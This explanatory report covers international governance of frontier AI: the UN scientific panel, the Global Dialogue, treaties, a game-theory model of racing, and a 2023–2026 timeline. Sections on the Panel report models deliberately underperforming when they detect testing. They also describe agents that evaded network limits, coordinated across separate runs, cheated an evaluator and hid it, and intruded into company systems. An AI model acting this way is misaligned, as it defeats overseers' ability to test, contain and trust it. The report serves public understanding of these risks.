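# International institutions to assess and govern frontier AI risk

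## What could an international institution do about AI risk?

The international governance of frontier AI is governments' joint attempt to manage the risks of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It began in earnest in 2023. So far it has produced two United Nations bodies (a scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments), a series of summits, some national testing institutes and many proposals for something stronger. The proposals range from a committee that writes reports to an agency with the right to enter data centres and halt a company's work.

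*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of promises from sixteen companies that AGORA has archived, contains a workable definition of "frontier AI": highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Because this definition is relative, a model can drop off the frontier when a better one comes out, without becoming any less dangerous. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the frontier models of a year before were already outdated and widely available. An institution that monitors only the newest systems will miss capable older ones, but it will not be able to manage monitoring them all.

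In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Security Council about the risks of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems. He said individual countries could not contain these risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

An institution could do six things about risks like these. It could assess the evidence by gathering experts to work out what researchers know and where they disagree, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate. It could convene governments so that they talk and perhaps agree. It could set standards, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air travel. It could test AI systems by giving them structured tasks to find out what they can do and how they behave.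 It could verify compliance by checking whether a state or company has done what it agreed to do. And it could enforce rules by penalizing whoever breaks them or by stopping the breach.

Testing, verification and enforcement are different tasks in practice, though people often treat them as one. Testing a model produces knowledge about it. Verification means checking whether a promise has been kept, which may not involve examining a model at all. An inspector might only count the chips in a data centre, for example. Enforcement means punishing breaches, and even an excellent inspectorate may depend on another body to act on its reports.

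Governments also have to give up more for some of the six than for others. They give up almost nothing by letting a scientist sit on an expert panel, but a great deal by admitting foreign inspectors to their most valuable computing facilities. This is one reason a single body need not do all six. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a division of labour already taking shape, in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, national governments write and enforce the law, and independent evaluators check compliance. Who has the power to enforce across borders remains unsettled.

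### Resolutions, promises and treaties

An institution's powers depend on its founding text. A resolution of the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, is the easiest founding text to obtain. Under the Charter of the United Nations, the Assembly "may make recommendations" to the members (Article 10), approves the organisation's budget and divides the cost among them (Article 17), and may create subsidiary organs (Article 22). So a resolution can create a new body within the UN and give it tasks, but it is only advice to governments and companies outside.

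The UN General Assembly founded the UN Panel, the scientific body that Bengio co-chairs, in August 2025 by adopting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the project a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It lost by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Panel went ahead despite American opposition, but the vote did not oblige the United States to give it any information.

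A voluntary commitment can be much stronger in content than a resolution without binding anyone. At Seoul the sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company sets its own threshold, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it. A company may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly, and the text contains no penalties.

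Only a treaty creates a legal duty between states. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out the rules. Parties to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith (Article 26) and cannot use their domestic law to excuse a failure to do so (Article 27). A state becomes a party by consenting, often by signing and later ratifying. It may join with reservations that exempt it from particular clauses, unless the treaty forbids them. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that does not join (Article 34).

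That last rule matters more for AI than for most subjects because so few countries host frontier developers. If 190 states ratified a strict AI treaty and the United States and China did not, the treaty would not cover most of the companies it was meant for. Even in the countries that ratified it, the treaty would bind companies only once their government had written it into national law. A binding treaty can also lack any way to verify compliance. Ho and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention, for which negotiations over verification failed.

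### Two typologies from 2023

Most current proposals derive from ideas that researchers sorted into types in 2023. Ho and ten colleagues, including Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, listed eight functions for international institutions, in two groups. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

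They then combined the functions into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would do for AI roughly what the IPCC does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states adopt them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems and spread access to them, following the example of the vaccine alliance Gavi. An AI Safety Project would bring together researchers and computing power for safety work, as CERN does for particle physics.

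The paper is still worth reading because the authors were modest about what these institutions could achieve. They thought the aim of a Commission worthwhile in most circumstances, but doubted that a body with broad political representation could reach scientific consensus on such an unsettled subject. Smaller and less official panels might do better. They also described a range of monitoring options for the Governance Organization, and noted that more intrusive monitoring makes an agreement harder to reach. The least intrusive option is for states to report on themselves, as under the Paris Agreement. A stronger option is for an outside body to check whether each country has adopted and applied good rules, as ICAO does. The most intrusive is for inspectors to look for large data centres and enter them, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear sites.

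In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models by each institution's main job: establishing what scientists agree on, brokering political agreement and norms, aligning national policies and rules, enforcing limits, keeping relations stable and responding to emergencies, running joint research, or sharing out access to AI and its benefits. Proposals for enforcement were particularly common, and many were for some kind of "IAEA for AI".

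One critic of proposals for an international AI panel pointed out that almost two decades of multilateral climate assessments came before the IPCC, whereas AI has no such groundwork. Others noted that companies restrict access to the data the panel would need. A forum with very broad membership may move slowly and settle for weak agreements that every member will accept, while a narrow one can provoke disputes over who was left out, especially China.

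Neither typology assigns the testing of AI systems to a separate institution. Ho and colleagues placed evaluations partly under safety research and partly under monitoring, which made sense in July 2023, when the British government's testing body was still a proposal. Governments have since built testing capacity faster than almost anything else on the list, but at the national level. Access and joint research can also help control risk. Ho and colleagues suggest that a state that gains little from safety rules might accept them in exchange for advanced models or computing power.

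### Why not leave it to national governments?

The plainest reason to act internationally is that the harm crosses borders. Ho and colleagues argued that a country's own rules may fail to protect even its own people, since they can use AI products from abroad and can be harmed by misuse or accidents elsewhere. In 2023 this was largely a prediction. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister disclosed that an agent built by OpenAI, an American company, had got into a government health-statistics system. An Australian review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data, as Biometric Update reports, so the damage was slight. The case is still one of the clearest examples of the problem, because Australian law had no control over how the company ran its tests.

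Another reason is competition. A government that expects large economic or military gains from AI will hesitate to slow its own companies while a rival's companies keep going. Ho and colleagues observed that politicians were already citing national competitiveness to argue against regulation.

States also have unequal expertise. In the opinion piece *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) pointed out that British and American government institutes test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies, while no multilateral body has the technical staff to examine a laboratory's work. He asked why the other 191 states should go without the assurance these two have. Countries also depend on others for access to models, not only for information about them. In June 2026, Biometric Update reports, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two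 of its models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone for 18 days.

A serious counterargument is that national regulation may be enough, and Maas and Villalobos set out several versions of it. A large market's rules can spread worldwide because companies find it simpler to follow one strict rule everywhere than to build different products. Scholars call this the "Brussels Effect" when the European Union does it. A country that controls a bottleneck, such as the supply of advanced chips, can use export controls. Many international lawyers add that existing law, on human rights or on the responsibility of states, already covers AI. Maas and Villalobos also warn that states have recently preferred to expand existing institutions and sign non-binding agreements rather than found new bodies.

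The reply is right that a handful of governments have the frontier developers within their jurisdiction, and that if those governments regulated well, the international problem would be much smaller. The reply is weaker for other countries. European rules on selling a product do not clearly cover what a company does in its own laboratory before it sells anything, and the 2026 incidents, including the Australian one, happened during testing. A country without frontier developers therefore has to rely on the developers' home government to act. Whether that government acts depends largely on what it thinks its rival is doing, which some simple game theory helps explain.

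### An illustration with two countries

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to develop AI cautiously or to race. The numbers below are invented and represent how good each outcome is for each country.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If country B is cautious, country A gets 3 from caution and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 1 from caution and 2 from racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both were cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and talking does not solve it, because each country would sign a promise of caution and then break it.

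An enforced agreement does solve the racing problem. Suppose inspectors catch a racing country with probability *p*, and a caught country loses *f* from its payoff. Racing then lowers a country's payoff by *pf* on average. If its rival is cautious, country A gets 3 from caution and 4 − *pf* from racing. If its rival races, A gets 1 from caution and 2 − *pf* from racing. In both cases, caution is better once *pf* is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half of all racers, for example, the penalty must be above 2. If either *p* or *f* is zero, racing remains the better choice however large the other is.

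Now suppose only the lone racer's payoff changes, falling to 2.5, perhaps because a country that rushes is likely to lose control of its own systems. A then does better with caution if B is cautious (3 against 2.5), but still does better by racing if B races (2 against 1). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Mutual caution is stable once the countries reach it, but so is mutual racing, so the outcome depends on whether each country trusts the other to be cautious. If A puts the chance that B will be cautious at *q*, A's expected payoff is 1 + 2*q* from caution and 2 + 0.5*q* from racing, so caution is better when *q* exceeds two thirds.

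In the assurance game, an institution with no power to punish can still help a lot. Shared evidence may convince governments that the lone racer's prize is 2.5, and exchanges of test results and incident reports may raise each side's confidence that the other will hold back to more than two thirds. But the evidence has to convince both sides. If A still believes that the prize is 4, A will race, and B, knowing this, will race too, even if B is convinced of the danger. It therefore matters a lot whether rival governments accept a panel's findings as impartial.

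Which game governments are in probably varies by issue. The American delegate who opposed the UN Panel spoke of technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century", which suggests the United States sees a payoff of 4. Bengio's warning about loss of control suggests a payoff of 2.5, as does a similar one that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave at the same Security Council meeting. Few governments gain from letting terrorists design pathogens with AI, and Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements on risks like this, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A general slowdown is much closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Ho and colleagues drew a similar distinction without the arithmetic. They saw monitoring and the control of inputs as possible aids to safe development, but as definite requirements for managing geopolitical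 rivalry.

The model leaves out a lot. Real governments choose repeatedly and can respond to a betrayal later, there are more than two of them, and companies make many of the decisions.

### From 2023 to 2026

Most institution-building since 2023 has gone into the light functions, those that could suffice in an assurance game.

- 2023: António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* In November the British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.
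- March 2024: The General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. The United States led it, and more than 120 states co-sponsored it, according to Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*.
- May 2024: Ten countries and the European Union agreed a declaration at the Seoul summit, the text of which is in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The companies made their safety commitments at the same event.
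- September 2024: All 193 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a general pledge of cooperation that prepared the ground for new UN bodies.
- August 2025: The General Assembly founded the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, the annual meeting on AI governance.
- February 2026: The Panel's 40 members began three-year terms.
- July 2026: The Panel released its first assessment, and the Global Dialogue met for the first time, in Geneva. One of its chairs counted more than 4,000 participants and representatives from 170 countries, as Donmez (2026) reported in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*. In the same month China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills.
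- 21 September 2026: Twenty-two political leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution for standards and verification. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists Canada, Germany and Australia among the countries behind the call, and notes the absence of the United States, China, Britain and France.
- 23 September 2026: The Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser told it that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", a remark that the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes. A narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents came out of the same weeks.
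- Next on the calendar: an informal General Assembly meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, and the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

The table below lists the main bodies and what each does now. None of them verifies or enforces compliance with an international rule on frontier AI. Binding duties exist under the EU's AI Act and Californian law, for instance, but European and Californian authorities apply them.

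| Body | Functions it performs | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Assessing evidence | General Assembly resolution |
| Global Dialogue | Convening governments | General Assembly resolution |
| International AI Safety Report | Assessing evidence | An initiative of the Bletchley summit, separate from the UN Panel |
| AI summits (Bletchley, Seoul and successors) | Convening governments; gathering voluntary commitments | Non-binding declarations |
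| British and American AI safety institutes | Testing systems | National governments, and voluntary agreements with companies |
| International standards bodies (ISO and IEC) | Setting standards | Voluntary adoption |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Convening governments | Agreement among its signatories |

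## How does the UN's scientific panel assess AI risk?

The 40 members of the UN Panel assess AI risk by synthesising existing research. They do not test AI systems, and companies have no duty to show them anything. Their influence depends on whether rival governments accept what they write as impartial, so it matters a great deal who picks the members, who pays for the work, and who can change the text.

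### From a recommendation to a resolution

Guterres's High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed a scientific panel in its September 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The panel's members would serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, a quarterly research digest, and extra reports when new risks appeared. The advisory body also recommended a new AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the panel's work.

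Within days, governments accepted the core of the idea and decided in the Global Digital Compact to create a panel. They left its terms for later negotiations, which took eleven months. The UN General Assembly set the terms in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. It kept the annual report and the provision that members serve in a personal capacity, but replaced the quarterly digests with thematic briefs that the Panel may issue "as it deems necessary". The Assembly did not create an office for the Panel, which has to rely on existing UN staff.

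Countries disagreed mainly about government influence over the Panel, according to Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the developing countries wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and a larger say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any such channel. The two sides agreed more easily on keeping large technology companies at a distance. They also wanted UN agencies to handle only logistics, because those agencies compete with each other for mandates and donor money.

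The resolution partly reflects both positions. The Secretary-General draws up the list of members, but he must give "due consideration to nominations from Member States". Governments do not approve the Panel's reports, but the Co-Chairs must appear before the Assembly up to twice a year to hear governments' views.

Oweke calls the resolution vague and attributes this to political expediency, since governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles. The climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of all member states that sets the rules for handling conflicts of interest, approving reports and making decisions. The UN Panel has no such plenary, and the resolution contains no rule for settling disagreements among its 40 members.

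### What the mandate allows

Under paragraph 1, members serve three-year terms, and their main task is to write an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In principle, the Panel may write, for example, that nobody has a reliable way to detect a model that hides its abilities, but not that governments should therefore ban such models. The members elect two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first are Bengio, a Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

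Under paragraph 2, candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that may affect their impartiality, and must keep their disclosures up to date once appointed. The Assembly did not require the disclosures to be published or define which conflicts are serious enough to exclude a candidate. Paragraph 3 allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees.

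The preamble excludes military matters from the Panel's scope. Guterres himself seemed to forget this in February 2026, when a journalist asked him about the use of AI in Gaza. According to the United Nations transcript, he said he hoped the Panel would help clarify how people are turning AI into weapons. The Panel has since read the limit strictly, leaving out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. It can therefore consider terrorists who use AI to make a pathogen, but not an army that does the same. This distinction is awkward for general-purpose models, which both groups could use.

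Paragraphs 10 to 12 cover the Panel's support and its future. The Secretary-General must find a secretariat "within existing resources and mandates", and states, companies and foundations may give money if the gifts are public. The Assembly may then decide whether the Panel's terms continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, about halfway through the members' terms. Because paragraph 12 uses the word "may" and the resolution has no expiry date, the natural reading is that the Panel continues if the Assembly decides nothing. But the review will give the Panel's opponents a chance to try to close it or narrow its mandate.

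### Members and money

More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats. Guterres sent the Assembly a single list of names. The members come from 37 countries, eight of them African. Only the United States, China and Germany have two members each, although the United States voted against the appointments.

The cap on affiliations limits how many members can come from any one company, but it does not exclude people who work in the industry. By the Council on Foreign Relations' count, four of the 40 members have their main job at large American technology firms. They bring knowledge that few academics have, but their employers have a stake in the findings, so it is a pity that the resolution does not require members' disclosures to be public.

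The Panel had funding problems from the start. At the same February press conference, a journalist pointed out that the UN expected to run out of cash in July, the month of the Panel's first deadline. Guterres answered that he was sure there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding". The published acknowledgements list the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain as donors, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund of eBay's founder. The secretariat wrote that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them, so "existing resources" were evidently not enough. The list gives no amounts and doesn't include the United States or China, the two countries with most of the frontier developers.

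In September 2026, the British news outlet Byline Times alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. This is one outlet's allegation, and a tie to a donor does not show that the donor changed a finding. The Panel's harshest publication so far concerns OpenAI. Still, a body that depends on donations will keep facing this suspicion, and publishing the amounts it receives and its members' interests would be an easy way to reduce it.

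The secretariat is also contentious. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted to give it to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to spread the work across several agencies. Staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO take part, but the office's head, Amandeep Gill, coordinates them. The people who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content and to the United Nations University on administrative matters. The Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the press release for its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

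### A report in three months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July, a few days before the Global Dialogue in Geneva. In between, its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report covers seven domains, including AI science, the economy, child safety and culture. The members treat it as a baseline and plan to consult outside experts more widely.

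The Panel's members describe the report's content as a "broad consensus" and say that no member need endorse every point. They also call their agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". Readers can infer that most members accept most of the report, but outsiders cannot tell whether the two Chinese members, or the members who work for technology companies, accept any particular sentence. The Panel says its mandate includes documenting disagreements as well as consensus, but this wording hides the disagreements.

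The report's main theme is what the members call the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they regulate, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Much of section 2.1 explains why the evidence is hard to get.

Companies know far more about their AI systems than outsiders do. They also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. Drugs and aircraft have to pass independent assessment, but the Panel concluded that assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Several leading developers now hold back models that exceed a risk threshold, but each developer defines its own threshold and no outside body verifies it.

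Reliable testing is also difficult. If a model memorised the answers to a public test during training, a high score is weak evidence that it would do well on similar questions. Other tests have become too easy to distinguish between the leading models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best models scored 36% in 2023 and about 95% by 2026.

A model that recognises when it is being tested is a more serious problem. Suppose a laboratory tests whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. If the model can tell the test from ordinary use, and can also mislead people about its abilities, it can underperform on purpose. The laboratory would then release a system more dangerous than it appeared in testing. The Panel considers deliberate underperformance possible whether or not a person instructs the model to do it.

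The members see three ways to improve matters, all with drawbacks:

- Testers can make a model carry out a task in a realistic environment instead of answering questions. These environments cost much more to build than a quiz, and few organisations have paid for them.
- Researchers can look inside the model. They might train a classifier, for example, to detect dishonesty from the model's internal activity. An outside evaluator can do this with a closed model only if the company grants deep access.
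- Developers can monitor how people use a system after release. This does not work for models that anyone can download and run out of the developer's sight.

The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws and technical standards to voluntary promises. Most apply at the company level, and hardly any include a way to measure whether they work. Many rules require human oversight, for example, but nobody has turned this into a requirement an inspector could measure, and putting a human reviewer at every step does not automatically improve the outcome. The Panel also wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, including the model, its tools, its surroundings and its users. An agent with access to the internet and a company's code poses different risks from the same model in a chat window.

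Although the Panel is barred from making prescriptions, its members gave a good deal of advice. They wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. They also called a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", which would complement the existing summits and standards bodies. This modest suggestion may well be right, but it also favours the UN, which hosts the Panel.

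Section 4 lists what the members could not conclude, which makes it the most useful part for judging the rest. They do not know whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for a whole economy. They accept that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but consider the size of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, poorly understood. They also found little evidence on whether governance instruments work in practice, so the Panel cannot yet offer governments much guidance on which rules to adopt.

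At the launch, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report supports that statement, since the panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. But it does not forecast catastrophe, which would be a much stronger claim.

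### The first thematic brief

In July the Panel planned briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and governance instruments. Its first brief, published on 21 September 2026, instead covered the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, outlines how agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions between May and July and communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate. The agents also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and a second company. No person directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger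 Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

The members defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it: a goal that conflicts with what people intend, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in this case, which occurred outside a laboratory experiment.

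The brief offers two possible explanations for the incident. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, and a better-sealed test environment would have prevented the breach. The more serious one is that current training methods can give agents goals of their own, and that agents will knowingly break safety instructions and conceal their actions to pursue those goals. Stronger containment would address the first problem but may not address the second, because a capable enough agent could understand the containment and plan around it. The Panel did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it presented practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations.

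The press release was less restrained, saying that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". The same day, several members warned reporters against apocalyptic language, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. One of them, Google DeepMind executive Joëlle Barral, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolation. The brief mostly respects that distinction.

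### Two other ways to assess a risk

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, is a similar effort that predates the UN Panel. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers who commented on the drafts, but the writers decided the final content. The report has a narrower scope than the Panel, covering what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. The United States supported the first edition in January 2025 but not the second.

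The two assessments are not fully independent. Bengio is involved in both, and the Panel cites the Safety Report for some of its own most important statements, including those on the evidence dilemma, the reliance on developers' goodwill and the fragmentation of governance. A government that finds the same conclusion in both documents should not count it as two independent confirmations.

The Panel adds breadth and standing. It cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Those countries had a vote on the Panel's creation, and many of them have a member from their own country or a neighbouring one. The Panel also reports findings on their concerns. For example, its report describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous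 insecticides". The Panel therefore has to divide its attention between frontier risk and many other subjects.

The climate panel works very differently, because governments take part throughout.

| | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report | Climate panel (IPCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed | More than 100 experts under one chair | Hundreds of scientists |
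| Role of governments | Appoint members and comment; do not approve the text | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve the summary |
| Scope | All non-military AI | General-purpose AI | Climate change |
| Rhythm | Yearly, with briefs in between | Roughly yearly, with updates in between | Six to seven years |

Government delegates approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, while the scientists check that each sentence still fits the underlying report. This is slow, and it gives every government a chance to soften phrases it dislikes. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. But governments find it hard to dismiss the text later once they have argued over every line and accepted it.

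Unlike the climate panel, the UN Panel does not need governments to approve its reports line by line. No government can water down its findings, and it produced a report in three months. But no government has committed itself to anything in that report, and the United States can ignore the Panel without consequence. This is a weakness in an institution whose value lies in convincing rivals. Line-by-line approval would not obviously fix it, because Washington and Beijing could block findings about their own companies, and a text that took years to agree would describe AI systems that nobody uses any more.

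### Can the Panel assess systems it cannot examine?

The resolution gives the Panel no right to access models, test results or company records. It only allows members to consult outside experts "informally". Critics can cite the preliminary report in support of their case, because the Panel depends on what developers publish and so has the same information gap the report describes.

One reply is that the climate panel does no research of its own either, and it is still considered useful for synthesising what others have published. The comparison is limited because climate scientists around the world can measure the atmosphere independently, while a frontier model and most of the evidence about it belong to one company.

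The Panel could write its Hugging Face brief because OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed what happened, and because METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had investigated independently. The brief was useful because it set the incident against wider research and explained its implications. But incidents that companies keep secret will not appear in a brief, and the Panel itself noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. After the brief came out, Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and national safety institutes to engage with the Panel, but they are not required to do so.

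The objection is sound if one expects the Panel to certify that a model is safe, which is a job for bodies with access to the models, such as the national institutes. It is weaker if the Panel's job is to explain published evidence to governments with few experts of their own. Many governments, including several rich ones, have few such experts.

### An annual report on a fast-moving field

The next annual report is due for the Global Dialogue of May 2027, ten months after the first. In the preliminary report, the Panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace holds, the length will grow by a factor of about 2.7 to 5.7 over those ten months. A government that relied on the July 2026 report until the next one appeared would have a badly outdated picture of what AI agents can do.

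The United Nations described the Panel as "designed to move with the technology", with thematic briefs between the annual reports. The September brief fits that description fairly well, because it appeared about two months after the activity it describes and covered a subject that was not on the Panel's published list of plans.

Thematic briefs can come out faster than annual reports but, as Oweke pointed out, they get less scientific scrutiny. The Panel released this one as an unedited advance version. Publishing more often also doesn't remove the delay in the research itself, so a synthesis is always somewhat behind the newest models. For example, the Panel reported that AI agents beat human researchers on engineering tasks of up to two hours, but called the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the systems had improved since the study.

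### Did politics choose the experts?

The members were chosen through a political process. The Secretary-General had to balance regions and genders and consider governments' nominees before the Assembly voted. A purely scientific academy would probably have picked more specialists in frontier models from fewer countries.

To safeguard their independence, members serve as "experts on mission", a UN legal status, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. That promise cannot protect a member whose government or employer pressures them in private. Other ways of choosing members would also have had problems. Direct appointment by governments would have tied members more closely to those governments, and a self-selected group of scientists would have had little claim to speak to 193 countries.

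The better test is whether politics has distorted the text, and the evidence is mixed. A Google DeepMind executive and members from China and Russia helped write the preliminary report, yet it contains warnings that powerful interests cannot have liked, about dependence on developers' goodwill, mass surveillance and "authoritarian capture".

The Panel was more guarded when it described particular abuses. In a passage on elections, it recounts how someone cloned the voice of "a sitting Head of State" for phone calls urging people not to vote in a primary, but it does not name the country. These were evidently the fake Joe Biden calls in New Hampshire in January 2024. Romania, whose constitutional court annulled a presidential election, is named only in a footnote. The Panel freely names the United States and China when discussing computing power, but so far it has been more cautious about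 governments than about companies. Its September brief has OpenAI in the title.

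## What can the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance decide?

Every year the UN Panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules, and its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, produced only a summary that the two chairs wrote and no government had to approve. The chairs of the second session, in New York in May 2027, must try to get governments to agree on which problems matter most.

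### What the resolution allows

The UN General Assembly set the Dialogue's terms in resolution 79/325, which also created the Panel. Under paragraph 4, participants "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", so that AI can serve the UN's development goals and the digital gaps between and within countries can close. The paragraph contains seven topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
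- gaps in capacity, including developing countries' access to AI applications, powerful computers and the skills to use them
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- whether different countries' approaches to governance can work together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

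Safety is only one of the Dialogue's seven topics, though it is listed first, and the General Assembly did not mention frontier models. The Dialogue, like the Panel, does not cover military AI. Some of its aims also conflict. For example, open models are cheap for poorer countries to use and adapt, but their developers cannot monitor how people use them after release.

Paragraphs 5 and 6 limit the Dialogue to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN event. Those two days must include a segment for ministers and other senior officials, the Panel's report and the thematic discussions. If each of the 163 national delegations that came to Geneva had spoken for five minutes, the speeches alone would have taken more than thirteen hours.

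Under paragraph 7, the President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Governments are tied to wording they have negotiated, as with the climate panel's summaries, but the Co-Chairs' summary only records what the two ambassadors heard. Because governments don't negotiate it, they can't veto it and it doesn't commit them to anything.

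Paragraph 8 goes further, but only for the second session, whose Co-Chairs must consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". The Assembly did not define a common understanding, so the result could be a page of shared concerns or a list of projects with deadlines. It also set no voting rule for the consultations. UN diplomats usually seek consensus in such cases, meaning that nobody objects strongly enough to block the text, so one determined government could probably hold up a sentence it disliked. Any agreed text would only be an input to the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, which is a pledge rather than a treaty.

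### Geneva, 6 and 7 July 2026

Preparations began in January 2026 with regional, thematic and online consultations, and organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the UN's launch announcement, which IT-Online published. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

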